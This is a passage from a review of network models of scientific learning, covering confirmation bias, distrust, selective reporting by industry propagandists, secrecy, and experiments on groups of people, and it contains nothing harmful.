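Rosenstock and colleagues reran the exploration model with eight researchers and exploration rates of 0.05 and 0.35. They raised the risky option's average payoff from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, and also tried a smaller standard deviation of 3. The cycle's lead at the lower exploration rate and the complete graph's lead at the higher rate both shrank as the risky option's payoff rose or became less variable. They ran only 100 simulations at each setting, but the pattern matches what they found in Zollman's model.

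Batch size explains why. Each researcher in the re-test made 50 trials a round. With the original payoffs, a batch of 50 trials of the risky option has about a 22% chance of averaging below 0, which would make the better option look worse. If the average payoff is 4, the chance is below 0.1%, which leaves hardly any misleading batches for a sparse network to contain or for exploration to correct.

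Less communication helps only when good data are scarce, so Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond by sharing less data. They argue that stubborn or exploring researchers would prevent a premature choice just as well, while everyone could still use all the evidence. They say the same of stricter standards for how much data a community needs before it accepts or rejects a theory, like those that some social sciences have adopted after finding that many published results did not replicate.

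A rough calculation shows how much a standard of this kind could help. At Zollman's original settings, ten fully connected researchers lose B in about 11% of runs. Suppose that those who start with B agree not to drop it until the group has pooled two million trials of it, which takes five researchers 400 rounds. B succeeds 50.1% of the time, so by then it has only about a 0.2% chance of showing more failures than successes. The chance that a researcher who began undecided would abandon it, then or later, is about 0.5%.

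The standard does harm when B is the worse treatment. If B succeeds 49.9% of the time, two million trials of it produce about 2,000 fewer successes than A would, and researchers who were free to stop would usually have stopped sooner. Choosing the number of trials also requires some idea of how far apart the options are. Rosenstock and colleagues objected to sparse networks because communities don't know this, so their objection also applies to their own remedy. But an evidence standard that is too strict is easier to correct, since everyone can see the results and notice that the question has been settled.

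### Doubting results that don't fit

*Confirmation bias* is people's tendency to look for information that supports what they already believe and to resist information that doesn't. Psychologists mostly regard it as a fault. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) restate a model from their 2024 paper in which a moderate amount of it helps a group.

The model is close to Zollman's 2010 version, with B succeeding 50% of the time and A 49.9%. Everyone sees every batch, and each researcher always accepts her own. She accepts a colleague's batch with probability λ^t, where λ is the probability she would have given to exactly that number of successes. The exponent t measures her intolerance. When t is 0, she accepts everything. As t rises, she rejects more, especially results that surprise her.

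A batch of 1,000 trials has 1,001 possible results, so λ is small even for the most likely one. The table illustrates this for a researcher who has seen a lot of data and estimates the option's success rate at 50%.

| Intolerance, t | Chance that she accepts a batch with 500 successes | Chance that she accepts a batch with 468 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6% |
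| 0.75 | 6% | 1% |

Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations at each setting. Within this range, groups of any size agreed on B more often when their members were more intolerant. Groups without the bias all agreed within 10,000 rounds, but at an intolerance of 0.75, a few groups had still not agreed after 30,000 rounds.

Their explanation is that a researcher who prefers B needs more bad news before she gives it up, so the group tests both options for longer. The table suggests that reduced communication may also contribute. In a group of ten with an intolerance of 0.5, a researcher accepts at most about 1.4 of her nine colleagues' batches in an average round, while a member of a cycle receives two. The bias therefore cuts communication about as much as a sparse network does, even when the results are exactly what she expected. Some of the gain probably comes from this loss of shared evidence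 rather than from her preference for agreeable results. Modellers could separate the two effects by simulating researchers who discard the same share of results at random.

Moderate bias also helps in a different kind of model. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk simulated agents that adjust their estimates after each reward and give more weight to rewards that confirm their view. Groups learned to choose better between two options when their agents had this bias.

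In Gabriel and O'Connor's main model, researchers always have some chance of accepting even a very surprising result, so every group eventually agrees. In their earlier paper, they also tried a rule under which researchers reject sufficiently unlikely results. Some researchers who preferred A then ignored all the data that could have changed their minds, and the community split permanently.

### Doubting people who disagree

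Scientists also judge results by who reports them. In O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017), researchers trust a colleague less the further her credence is from their own. This is reasonable for an individual, since a colleague who seems wrong about the main question may also be careless with data. The model is otherwise Zollman's 2007 version on a complete graph, with groups of 2 to 20 researchers.

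A researcher who hears of a result considers two credences: the one she would hold if the report were accurate, and the one she would hold if it weren't. Her new credence is an average of the two, weighted by her trust in the report:

trust = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p)

Here d is the distance between her credence and her colleague's, m sets how quickly trust falls with distance, and p is the probability she assigned to the result before hearing of it. At a distance of 0 she trusts the report completely. Once m × d reaches 1, her trust equals p, so the report doesn't change her credence.

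In an example from the paper, one researcher has a credence of 0.6 in B and another has 0.3. B succeeds 60% of the time. The first researcher gets 7 successes in 10 trials, and her credence rises to 0.88. With full trust, her colleague would have moved from 0.3 to 0.68 and started using B. With m equal to 2, the colleague reaches only 0.45. Both moved towards the truth, but the distance between them grew from 0.3 to 0.43, so the colleague will trust the first researcher's next report less. If the first researcher reaches 0.99 while her colleague is still below 0.49, the colleague will ignore all her results from then on.

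Over all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of runs ended in agreement on B, 10% in agreement on A and 50% in a permanent split. The exact shares depend on which settings they included, but more distrust consistently produced more splits and left more people with the wrong belief. Results were worse still when researchers who strongly distrusted a colleague took her reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

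When m is 1, trust never falls all the way to zero, and every community eventually agrees, though it takes two to three times as long as with full trust. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried several other formulas for trust and found permanent splits only when a large enough difference in credence removed a colleague's influence completely. With confirmation bias, too, disagreement is temporary as long as every result has some chance of changing a researcher's mind, but it can become permanent when some results have no chance of doing so.

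O'Connor and Weatherall think something similar may have happened in research on Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, so they treat it with long courses. Most doctors attribute the lasting symptoms to earlier damage or other illnesses, and point to controlled trials in which long courses did not help. Both sides want to reduce patients' suffering and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's evidence. The model shows only that such distrust is enough to produce a lasting split, not that it did so here. If distrust is the cause, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers to review the evidence, because both sides might trust people whose views are closer to their own.

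### Distrust between groups

Distrust does less damage when it follows group membership instead of opinion. According to Wu and O'Connor, Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel simulated a community of two groups that distrust each other's results. Moderate distrust improved learning by keeping both options under test for longer. When distrust was very high, the groups learned so little from each other that the community was less likely to agree before the simulation ended.

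The difference from O'Connor and Weatherall's model probably comes from how trust changes as people learn. Group membership stays the same when beliefs change, so a researcher in one group who becomes convinced of B carries as much weight with the other group as before. In their model, trust depends on opinion, so she loses influence over the sceptics just when she has the most to teach them.

Fazelpour and Steel also modelled people who want to conform to members of their own group. Mixed communities learned better than uniform ones when this pressure was mild, because outsiders diluted it. They argue that recruiting scientists from more varied backgrounds could improve a community's conclusions. Jingyi Wu simulated one-way distrust, in which a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results. The marginalised group reached the truth more often than it would have in a community without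 this injustice. It learned from everybody's results, including those of the dominant group, which had less evidence and so spent longer testing options that turned out to be poor.

### Copying a good solution instead of the best one

In the landscape models of the previous section, a group can get stuck when everybody copies the best solution found so far. Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, asked what happens if they are less choosy. In her model, each solution is a string of 20 zeros and ones, so there are about a million of them, and small changes to a solution can lead to many different peaks. A hundred researchers on a random network improve their own solutions one digit at a time. At fixed intervals they can also copy a neighbour's solution. Researchers in one community copy the neighbour with the highest score, while those in the other copy a neighbour chosen at random from those doing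 better than they are.

The second community learned more slowly but ended up with better solutions in more than 74% of the settings Wu tried, including all those where researchers worked alone for at least one round between looks at their neighbours. The difference was larger on dense networks, because adding links lowered the final score of the community that copied the best, while the second community's score stayed high. Since random copying makes dense networks less risky, Wu offers it as a more practical alternative to cutting links.

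Random copying failed most often when researchers copied every round. Suppose one solution scores 2 and lies beside a peak of 4, while another scores 3 and lies beside a peak of 5. Researchers who copy the best all move to the solution that scores 3 and then find the peak of 5. Those who copy at random split between the two solutions. If the group at the lower one reaches the peak of 4 first, everybody may copy them before anyone finds the peak of 5. With more time between rounds of copying, researchers would probably find both peaks and then choose the higher one.

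A researcher who copies at random also gives up less than one who explores, because she never moves to a solution worse than the one she has. But researchers are still tempted to free-ride by copying the best. Wu tested a mixed community in which 40% of researchers copied at random and the rest copied the best. It did better than a community where everyone copied the best and worse than one where everyone copied at random. Within the mixed community, those who copied the best scored higher early on, and everyone ended with the same solution.

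This substitute would make no difference in Zollman's model, which has only two options. If one is better than a scientist's own, it is also the best, so the two rules are identical. The substitute also depends on accurate scores, which Wu's researchers have and Zollman's don't.

### Which of these could a real community use?

Wu and O'Connor reviewed most of these mechanisms as possible policies. They note that most of them delay agreement and, if too strong, can make a temporary disagreement permanent. Combining them is therefore risky. Zollman's stubborn researchers did worst on sparse networks, and a community that already has some distrust and confirmation bias may be close to the point where more diversity does harm.

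Wu and O'Connor reject several mechanisms as unethical or impractical. No one should promote injustice towards marginalised researchers to slow down a consensus. A community can instead give more attention to those researchers' work, which would pass on what they have learned from seeing everyone's results. Confirmation bias and stubbornness are hard to increase or reduce, and encouraging them could damage public trust if a few scientists kept attacking a sound consensus. However, Wu and O'Connor also warn that a campaign to remove confirmation bias from science might have drawbacks.

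They also think limiting communication is a poor policy, because scientists want to share their work and have many ways to do so, and science relies on a norm of sharing. They make an exception for short periods of separation. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced an image of a black hole, four teams worked in isolation with different methods before comparing their images. Because no team had influenced the others, they could be more confident in what they agreed on. This benefit differs from Zollman's, since the teams were using separate methods on one question rather than keeping rival theories under study.

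Wu and O'Connor most favour exploration organised by research funders. In principle, a community could copy the strategies that decision theorists recommend to a single gambler. Each scientist could spend a little of her time on less promising theories, or a few laboratories could work on them permanently and report to everyone else. But scientists choose their own topics, so Wu and O'Connor propose that funders give most of their money to the leading theories and set some aside for the others. Funders could spend more on exploration when accuracy matters more than speed.

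Wu and O'Connor see several difficulties. Some fields have many funders, who would have to coordinate. In the United States, businesses carry out about 75% of research and development and pay for 72% of it, and their priorities may differ from those of public agencies. Laboratories with expensive equipment can't easily switch topics, so those working on an unpopular theory might need long-term grants to survive. Their scientists would also be less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it, and Wu and O'Connor think funders may owe them compensation.

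Experts may also disagree about which theories are promising, and then a funder can't tell what counts as exploration. Wu and O'Connor suggest lotteries for such cases. Reviewers would reject the weakest proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and choose among the rest at random, possibly with better odds for approaches that most experts prefer. A lottery would also help unusual projects, which reviewers tend to turn down in favour of safe, familiar ones.

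In medicine, exploration conflicts with the principle of *equipoise*, which says that doctors should enrol patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A doctor who explores in Kummerfeld and Zollman's sense gives some patients a treatment she believes is worse, which the principle forbids. While the profession is divided, funders can avoid the conflict by paying doctors who favour each treatment to test the one they prefer. They can no longer do this once almost everyone favours A, which is when tests of B are most needed.

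How much a community should explore depends on the problem. It needs little exploration if testing one theory also provides evidence about its rival, but it may need a great deal, even of approaches that really are worse, if a poor solution may lead to a much better one. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that works less well than its rival and that doctors gradually stop using, but that would work extremely well in combination with a third treatment. No number of trials comparing the two drugs would reveal this.

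## What happens when some parties choose which results others see?

In every model so far, researchers who share their results share all of them. A company with a drug to sell may instead run trials likely to make the drug look good, fund the kind of research it likes, pass on only the studies that suit it, or read everyone else's results while keeping its own secret.

### A member who never gives up

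In a 2015 study of biased trials, the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) as their example. Doctors began giving this synthetic oestrogen to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. A controlled trial published in 1953 found no benefit, but American doctors kept prescribing it in pregnancy until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some daughters of women who had taken it.

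Holman and Bruner added an *intransigently biased agent* to a network like Zollman's. This agent favours the worse option whatever the evidence, and its trials of that option succeed more often than anyone else's, as a company's might if it enrolled only patients who were likely to do well. An honest but stubborn scientist would get the same results as anyone else who ran the same trials. Holman and Bruner concluded that a biased agent keeps the community from ever settling on the truth.

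In an invented example, treatment A succeeds half the time and the new treatment, B, only 45% of the time. Ten honest researchers know that B's rate is either 45% or 55%, and they work in batches of ten trials. Their batches of B average one more failure than successes. Every round, a company sends all ten researchers a batch of results for B that averages two more successes than failures.

If the ten researchers form a complete graph and all try B, their ten surplus failures outweigh the company's two surplus successes, and the researchers soon go back to A. The company's batches are then the only evidence about B, so credences in B rise until somebody tries it again. The evidence balances when two researchers are using B, so at any time about a fifth of the community is using the worse treatment, and this continues indefinitely. In a cycle, each researcher sees at most three honest batches,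 and two of them must be of B to offset the company's, so on average at least half the researchers use B. A researcher who hears only from the company uses B permanently.

More links among honest researchers help because they dilute the biased results. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, report that highly connected scientists also did better in Holman and Bruner's simulations. They add that Zollman's advice about sparse communities does not hold when an industry tries to sway the consensus.

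Holman and Bruner also let researchers choose whom to trust. Researchers can ignore results that are too improbable given what they already believe, which works better when batches are large. In the example, an honest researcher testing B in batches of ten would get six or more successes 26% of the time, so the company's typical result looks ordinary. In batches of 100, she would get 60 or more only about 0.2% of the time. The rule works only if the researchers' beliefs are roughly right when the company arrives. If they had learned about B mainly from the company, they would find honest results suspicious. Like the distrust in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, the rule could also divide honest researchers.

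### Funding without corruption

Holman and Bruner also argue in *Experimentation by industrial selection* that industry funding can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it, if researchers use different methods and the profession rewards merit.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* uses the example of a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. As Weatherall and colleagues summarise the history, some researchers measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found them highly successful. Others counted deaths and eventually showed that the drugs substantially increased mortality. Companies funded the researchers who measured heartbeats. Those researchers already used that method and believed in it, so the companies didn't have to change anyone's mind.

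Suppose that half the laboratories in a field measure heartbeats and half count deaths. Company money lets the heartbeat laboratories train twice as many students as the others, and these students later found their own laboratories and keep their teachers' methods. The ratio of heartbeat laboratories to death-counting ones goes from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1, so after three generations nearly nine laboratories in ten measure heartbeats. More communication cannot correct this, because the distortion comes from which studies researchers have the money to run, and everyone may already be reading every paper.

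Holman and Bruner considered independent funding as a remedy and found that, without further restrictions, it can make the problem worse. This is probably because a public funder who rewards past output would favour the laboratories that company money had already made productive.

Funding can also mislead people even when the research is correct. Weatherall and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry could use his findings to draw attention away from cigarettes.

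### Passing on only the convenient results

In 1954, a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised studies favourable to smoking and cast doubt on the rest. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this approach, together with selective publication of the industry's own research, the "Tobacco Strategy". Weatherall and colleagues built a model to find out whether the strategy could work on people who weigh all the evidence they see.

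The model adds policymakers and a *propagandist* to Zollman's community of scientists. The policymakers run no trials and influence nobody. They all start with a credence below 0.5 that B is better, although it is. In the tobacco case, B would stand for treating smoking as dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. Each scientist tests the option she prefers on a batch of n trials.
2. The scientists share their results on a cycle or a complete graph and update their credences.
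3. The propagandist looks at every batch, picks out those in which B failed more often than it succeeded, and sends them to all the policymakers.
4. Each policymaker updates on the batches of the k scientists she follows and on everything the propagandist sends.

The run ends when the scientists agree. Nobody falsifies anything, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists.

A single round shows how selective sharing misleads. Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time, and ten scientists each try it on ten patients. They get 7, 6, 6, 4, 5, 7, 3, 6, 5 and 6 successes, which is 55 out of 100. The propagandist shares only the batches with 4 and 3. A policymaker knows that B's rate is either 55% or 45%, and starts with a credence of 0.4 that it is 55%. She also sees the results of two scientists, who got 6 and 5.

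| What the policymaker sees | Successes | Her new credence that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| All ten batches | 55 of 100 | 0.83 |
| The two she follows | 11 of 20 | 0.50 |
| The two she follows, plus the propagandist's two | 18 of 40 | 0.23 |
| All ten, plus the propagandist's two | 62 of 120 | 0.60 |

In the last row, she has counted two batches twice. Weatherall and colleagues allow this because repetition often makes evidence more persuasive. When they ruled it out, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who followed many scientists.

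In one set of simulations, 20 scientists connected in a cycle tested B, which succeeded 55% of the time, in batches of ten trials. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. With the propagandist, the scientists still agreed on B, but the policymakers became convinced that A was better. Policymakers were harder to mislead when they followed more scientists or when B's advantage was larger. With large enough batches, the propagandist had almost no effect because misleading results were so rare.

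### How many scientists must a policymaker follow?

At the settings above, a batch of B contains on average one more success than failures. About 26% of batches contain more failures than successes, by an average of three, so the propagandist collects about 0.79 surplus failures per scientist per round. If every scientist tests B, a policymaker therefore moves towards the truth, on average, only if she follows more than 79% of them. The table gives this share for several settings, along with the share she would need if she counted repeated results only once.

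| B's success rate | Batch size | Share she must follow if she counts repeats | Share she must follow if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 1,000 | Even 100% is not enough | 85% |
| 55% | 5 | Even 100% is not enough | 59% |
| 55% | 10 | 79% | 44% |
| 55% | 20 | 47% | 32% |
| 55% | 100 | 8% | 8% |
| 70% | 20 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The first row uses Zollman's original settings. These shares depend almost entirely on 8nε², the measure of difficulty introduced earlier, so the propagandist does best on the same hard problems where sparse communication helps scientists.

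Adding scientists shrinks the Zollman effect, but Weatherall and colleagues found that it often makes policymakers' beliefs worse if each policymaker follows a fixed number of scientists. With B at 55% and batches of ten, a policymaker who follows ten scientists moves towards the truth, on average, when there are 12 in the field and away from it when there are 13. The extra scientists are honest and competent, but the policymaker sees only their misleading results.

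These results assume that the policymaker takes the propagandist's studies at face value. Suppose she knows that 20 scientists have each tested B on ten patients and that the propagandist sends her every unfavourable batch. She receives five, with 17 successes in 50 trials. If she takes them at face value, her odds that B is better fall by a factor of about 25. But she can infer that none of the other 15 batches was unfavourable, which would be unlikely if B were worse. When she takes this into account, her odds instead rise by a factor of about 16. Selective sharing works because policymakers don't know how the propagandist chose the studies, or how many others there were. A public register of every trial would show how many there were. Weatherall and colleagues mention adjusting for filtered evidence as a possible defence, but leave it to future work.

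They also don't claim that the model proves what happened with tobacco. Smoking was popular, and the industry gave politicians money, so policy might have changed slowly even without selective sharing. They think the simulations show that selective sharing could have had a large effect, and that the historical record makes it likely that it did.

### Small studies and balanced reporting

The propagandist can also pay for its own trials and release only those that favour A. Adding independent scientists then always helps, because their results give the propagandist nothing more to select from. The propagandist does best by splitting its budget into the smallest possible studies. If B succeeds 55% of the time, a single study of 1,000 patients has less than one chance in 1,000 of showing more failures than successes. With 1,000 studies of one patient each, the propagandist can publish about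 450 failures and no successes.

When the field is large and its studies are small, however, the propagandist often does better by passing on other people's results. This costs less, and critics can't dismiss the studies as industry-funded.

Small studies by independent scientists are therefore risky even when the scientists don't intend to mislead anyone. In another simulation, where scientists shared 100 trials per round, policymakers facing a propagandist had more accurate beliefs when a few scientists ran large batches than when many ran small ones. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and that scientists get credit for strong studies even when these find no effect. Alternatively, scientists could combine small studies before publishing them. This option also fits Zollman's account because it keeps many people involved,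 and it leaves no separate small results for others to select from.

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to, by giving both sides equal coverage. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine of the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who is the policymakers' only source and reports one result for B and one for A each round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but in many settings they did so much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

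In the table's settings, B succeeds 55% of the time and each batch has ten trials. A batch that favours B has on average 3.5 more successes than failures, and one that favours A has 3 more failures than successes. A balanced pair, with one batch of each kind, therefore has about 0.5 more successes than failures, compared with 2 for two random batches. Balanced reporting makes learning about four times slower here.

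### Results that flow only one way

A party that withholds all its results leaves others with less evidence but does not bias the evidence they see. The same is true if others ignore its results. Jingyi Wu's model of a dominant group that ignores a marginalised group's results also applies when the marginalised group withholds them, because the model represents both cases in the same way.

*Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023) starts with Zollman's 2007 model on a complete graph. Members of the dominant group update only on results from their own group, while members of the marginalised group update on everyone's. The community can end up agreeing on B, agreeing on A, or permanently split, with the marginalised group using B and the dominant group using A. The opposite split can't last, because if the dominant group keeps using B, the marginalised group sees its results and eventually follows.

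The marginalised group therefore always does at least as well as the dominant one. It also reliably does better than a fully open community, except on the easiest problems.

The dominant group does worse by not listening. Suppose there are 12 researchers, six in each group, with B at 51% and batches of ten. The dominant group behaves like a separate complete graph of six, which by the formula given earlier abandons B about 19% of the time, compared with about 9% for 12 researchers who all listen to one another. The community as a whole also agrees on B less often and more slowly, since it can't agree until the dominant group does.

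A laboratory that tried to apply Zollman's result by no longer reading other people's papers, while still publishing its own, would put itself in the dominant group's position, and other laboratories would benefit.

### Companies that read but don't publish

Industrial scientists typically read public research but keep their own findings private, which gives them an advantage over scientists who share theirs. Wu tested this with a version of Zollman's 2010 model, in which researchers are uncertain about both options. The secretive group found the better option more often than the open group. In more than 92% of the model's settings, it also did better than a fully open community, and the exceptions tended to be easy problems. When both groups succeeded, the secretive group usually found the better option first.

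Wu's secretive researchers gain more than ordinary free-riders do, because their silence keeps the open group exploring for longer.

The table shows Wu's results for 12 researchers in two equal groups, with success rates of 50% and 49% and one trial per round.

| | Chance that group 1 finds the better option | Chance that group 2 finds the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 58% | 58% |
| Group 1 withholds, group 2 shares | 63% | 56% |
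| Both withhold | 56% | 56% |

If the other group shares, withholding raises a group's chance of success from 58% to 63%. If the other group withholds, a group's chance is 56% whether it shares or withholds. Withholding is therefore never worse for a group, but both groups do worse if both withhold than if both share. Wu calls this a weak version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each act in their own interest and both end up worse off. The differences are small, but chance would move each figure by only about half a percentage point.

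If each group is slightly altruistic, giving the other's success a tenth of the weight in its decisions, sharing becomes its better choice when the other withholds. Wu suggests that this may help explain why academic scientists publish while companies don't, although academics could hardly agree to withhold as a group even if they wanted to. A secretive group also gains more when it is larger. One with two-thirds of the researchers succeeds 67% of the time if the others share.

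The advantage is less reliable when researchers search a rugged landscape of possible solutions, where the secretive group did better than a fully open community in only slightly more than half of the settings. A small secretive group often had too few people to develop its own best idea, so it dropped the idea when the open group found something that looked better at the time. Wu's model also assumes that companies gain only from learning the truth, but real companies may profit from reaching an answer first, which gives them a further reason for secrecy.

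### When do more links protect a community?

More links protect a community when they carry unselected results, but make it more vulnerable when they carry results from someone who reports selectively or runs biased trials. Zollman's problem remains in both cases, because links among honest researchers also spread results that are misleading by chance. Chance errors tend to cancel out as trials accumulate, but a consistent bias does not, so the case for dense links among honest researchers is strongest when someone is steadily supplying them with skewed evidence.

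The network among scientists affects policymakers mainly by changing how long the scientists take to agree. When B's success rate was 70% and batches were of 20, independent results outweighed the propagandist's, so policymakers learned more when scientists were on a cycle and took longer to agree. When B's success rate was 55% and batches were of five, the propagandist's results outweighed the independent ones, and policymakers did better when scientists were on a complete graph and agreed sooner. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that slow agreement can help scientists and harm the public.

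This comparison probably overstates the complete graph's advantage, because it leaves out the runs in which scientists agreed on A, which were up to a tenth of the total at some settings. On hard problems, a complete graph makes such runs more common. The advantage also disappears if the trials and the propaganda both continue after the scientists agree, because policymakers at the harder settings then eventually become sure of the wrong answer on either network.

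The remedy for one-way communication is to make the group that withholds its results share them. In Wu's example, making a secretive company share raises the open group's chance of success from 56% to 58% and lowers the company's from 63% to 58%. The company therefore has no reason to share voluntarily, and Wu suggests that policies requiring industry to share might be justified. Such a policy would have to cover every result, since a company that could choose which results to release would be in the same position as the propagandist.

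## Do human groups and the history of science show the effect?

The most direct test for the Zollman effect in people would be to have groups of volunteers face the choice in Zollman's model. They would choose repeatedly between a familiar option and a slightly better new one, with some groups seeing everyone's results and others only their neighbours'. The experimenters would compare how many groups of each kind gave up the better option for good. In his 2025 survey, Zollman cites several bandit experiments on people choosing alone but none on people in a network. He warns against applying the solo experiments uncritically to groups, and writes that many of the field's predictions about communities remain untested.

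Experimenters have instead given networks of people two kinds of task. In a *search*, people look for the best of many solutions, as in the landscape models described earlier, and can copy one another. In an *estimate*, they guess a quantity and revise their guesses after hearing other people's.

Neither the search task nor the estimation task tests Zollman's mechanism. A group searching for a solution can settle too early without any bad luck. People making an estimate already have all the information they will get, so they can't stop collecting it too soon. The search task is closer to a bandit problem, because nobody learns how good a solution is until somebody tries it.

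### Groups searching for a good solution

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had groups of people guess numbers. Each guess earned a score that the guesser's neighbours in the network could also see. In one experiment, group members tended to settle on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. In two others, networks of local clusters did better when the problem rewarded broad exploration, and networks with more long-distance links did better when it did not. Rosenstock and colleagues similarly found that the problem's difficulty affected which network did best when they reran Zollman's model.

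Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite on a problem they had designed to favour slow networks. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex search problem. The experiments compared eight networks, some of them "efficient", meaning that information reaches everybody in few steps. Groups that shared solutions did better on average than people working alone, and the efficient networks did better than the inefficient ones. Mason and Watts also found that individuals who explored did worse themselves but helped their group, which is the incentive problem that Kummerfeld and Zollman described.

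Later writers disagree about what this experiment showed. Zollman lists it among those in which limited information sometimes helped a group, and Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, call its findings inconclusive. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) cites it as finding the opposite of Lazer and Friedman's simulation and quotes its statement that efficient networks did "unambiguously better". Only the last reading matches the experimental paper's abstract. The experiment still provides little evidence about density, because every participant had three neighbours in every network. The networks differed in how many steps separated people, whereas Zollman mainly varied the number of links.

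Mason and Watts explain their result by how people chose between exploring and copying, which depended on the network, on strategic considerations and on how much better the highest peak was than the others. Simulated agents instead follow a fixed rule, and changing the rule can reverse the result, as Barkoczi and Galesic showed in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016). If this explains the disagreement, an experiment that holds people to one rule should get the result that simulations predict for that rule.

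### Eight wins out of eight

In an experiment reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) had 180 people with training in statistics compete to build predictive models, for a prize of up to $10 each. In one trial, participants predicted a company's weekly sales from any combination of 14 variables, which allows 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models. The variables interacted, so a change that improved one model could make another worse, and there were many local peaks, meaning models that no small change would improve.

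Each trial compared two groups working on the same problem from the same starting models. One group was fully connected, but its members saw only the group's four best models. In the other, the participants formed a ring, and each saw the models of the four people nearest to her, so everyone in both groups had four models to look at. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of 20. A ring of ten with four neighbours each has 20 of the 45 possible links, a density of 0.44, so it was much denser than Zollman's cycle.

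A competition lasted 15 rounds. In each round, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy another participant's whole model. If a change made her model worse, the program notified her and restored the previous version.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the sparser groups, because everybody had copied the best one available. By the end, the sparser group had a better average and a better top model in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, one kind of group or the other would win all eight about once in 128 times. The sparser groups' best models were 20% better on average. The sparser groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did.

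Both kinds of group explored equally often, but most people in the fully connected groups were exploring from nearly the same model, so their attempts covered a narrower range. In the trial that Brackbill and Centola describe in detail, the fully connected group had converged on a few moderately good models within two rounds. By the fifth round, most members of the sparser group had found models better than any of these.

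The evidence is strong for the situation Brackbill and Centola tested, but they designed it to match the assumptions of Lazer and Friedman's model. Participants could see how good a solution was and could never keep a worse one. Brackbill and Centola write that relaxing such conditions has produced conflicting results, and that they had in mind fields where people face strong pressure to show improvement at every step. A scientist who can work on an approach for a year while it performs badly has a protection that the participants lacked.

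### Partly connected groups

In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported a search experiment in which solutions built on one another. They compared fully connected groups with partly connected groups of the same size. Members of the fully connected groups copied the most successful players, and their solutions soon varied little. The partly connected groups kept more variety, which let them develop complex solutions that the fully connected groups never produced.

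In a cumulative task, variety keeps rival options under test and also gives subgroups solutions to combine. One subgroup's second-best solution may become part of something better than either subgroup has, like the drug in Wu and O'Connor's example that works only in combination. This is an argument for separate teams that meet from time to time rather than for fewer links in general.

Jonard and colleagues describe the experimental evidence that fewer links help as mixed. They cite a 2015 experiment by Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, in which more connection led people to gather information that overlapped less, but may also have discouraged exploration. A research field needs both varied information and exploration, and a network that helps with one may hinder the other.

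### Groups making an estimate

Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015) studied people who estimated a quantity and heard one another's answers. In one experiment, as Zollman summarises it, both the individual answers and the group's collective answer were more accurate in a *small-world* network than in a complete one. In a small-world network, most links join people who are close together and a few reach across the group.

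Sparser communication helped, but the explanation must differ from Zollman's, since there was no option for the participants to abandon. The result was surprising under a different theory, in which people average the opinions they hear, because that theory ranks the complete network among the best, as everybody in it has equal influence. In two other experiments that Zollman cites, by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, the group's estimate moved towards the initial guesses of the people with the most links. On tasks of this kind, unequal influence seems more clearly harmful than a large number of links.

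### What would a direct test take?

Testing the model as it stands may have been impractical, because a rough calculation suggests it would take thousands of people. With groups of ten, an experiment would need about 156 groups on each network, or some 3,100 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the complete graph's 89% and the cycle's 97%. If the true difference were two points, between 96% and 98%, it would need about 1,140 groups on each network, or nearly 23,000 people.

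The participants would also need a lot of time. Brackbill and Centola's competitions lasted 15 rounds. In Zollman's complete graph, if five of the ten researchers use B, 15 rounds of 1,000 trials each raise everyone's log-odds that B is better by about 0.6 on average, and chance typically shifts them by 1.1 up or down. A researcher who starts undecided must gain 9.2 to reach Zollman's standard of certainty. Experimenters could make B much better than A so that groups finish in an afternoon, but the effect shrinks on easier problems, so they would need still more groups to detect it.

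Stopping a simulation early can also change which network appears to do best. Jonard and colleagues simulated a bandit problem with success rates of 50% and 49%, in which each agent made one trial per round, and measured the share of agents who had the right answer at the end. After 2,000 rounds, sparser networks did better in groups of up to eight, but in groups of 12 or more the best density was about 0.35. After 10,000 rounds, sparser networks did better in groups of up to 12, and the best density for larger groups was about 0.2. Very sparse groups were slow to resolve their disagreements, and the extra rounds gave them time to do so.

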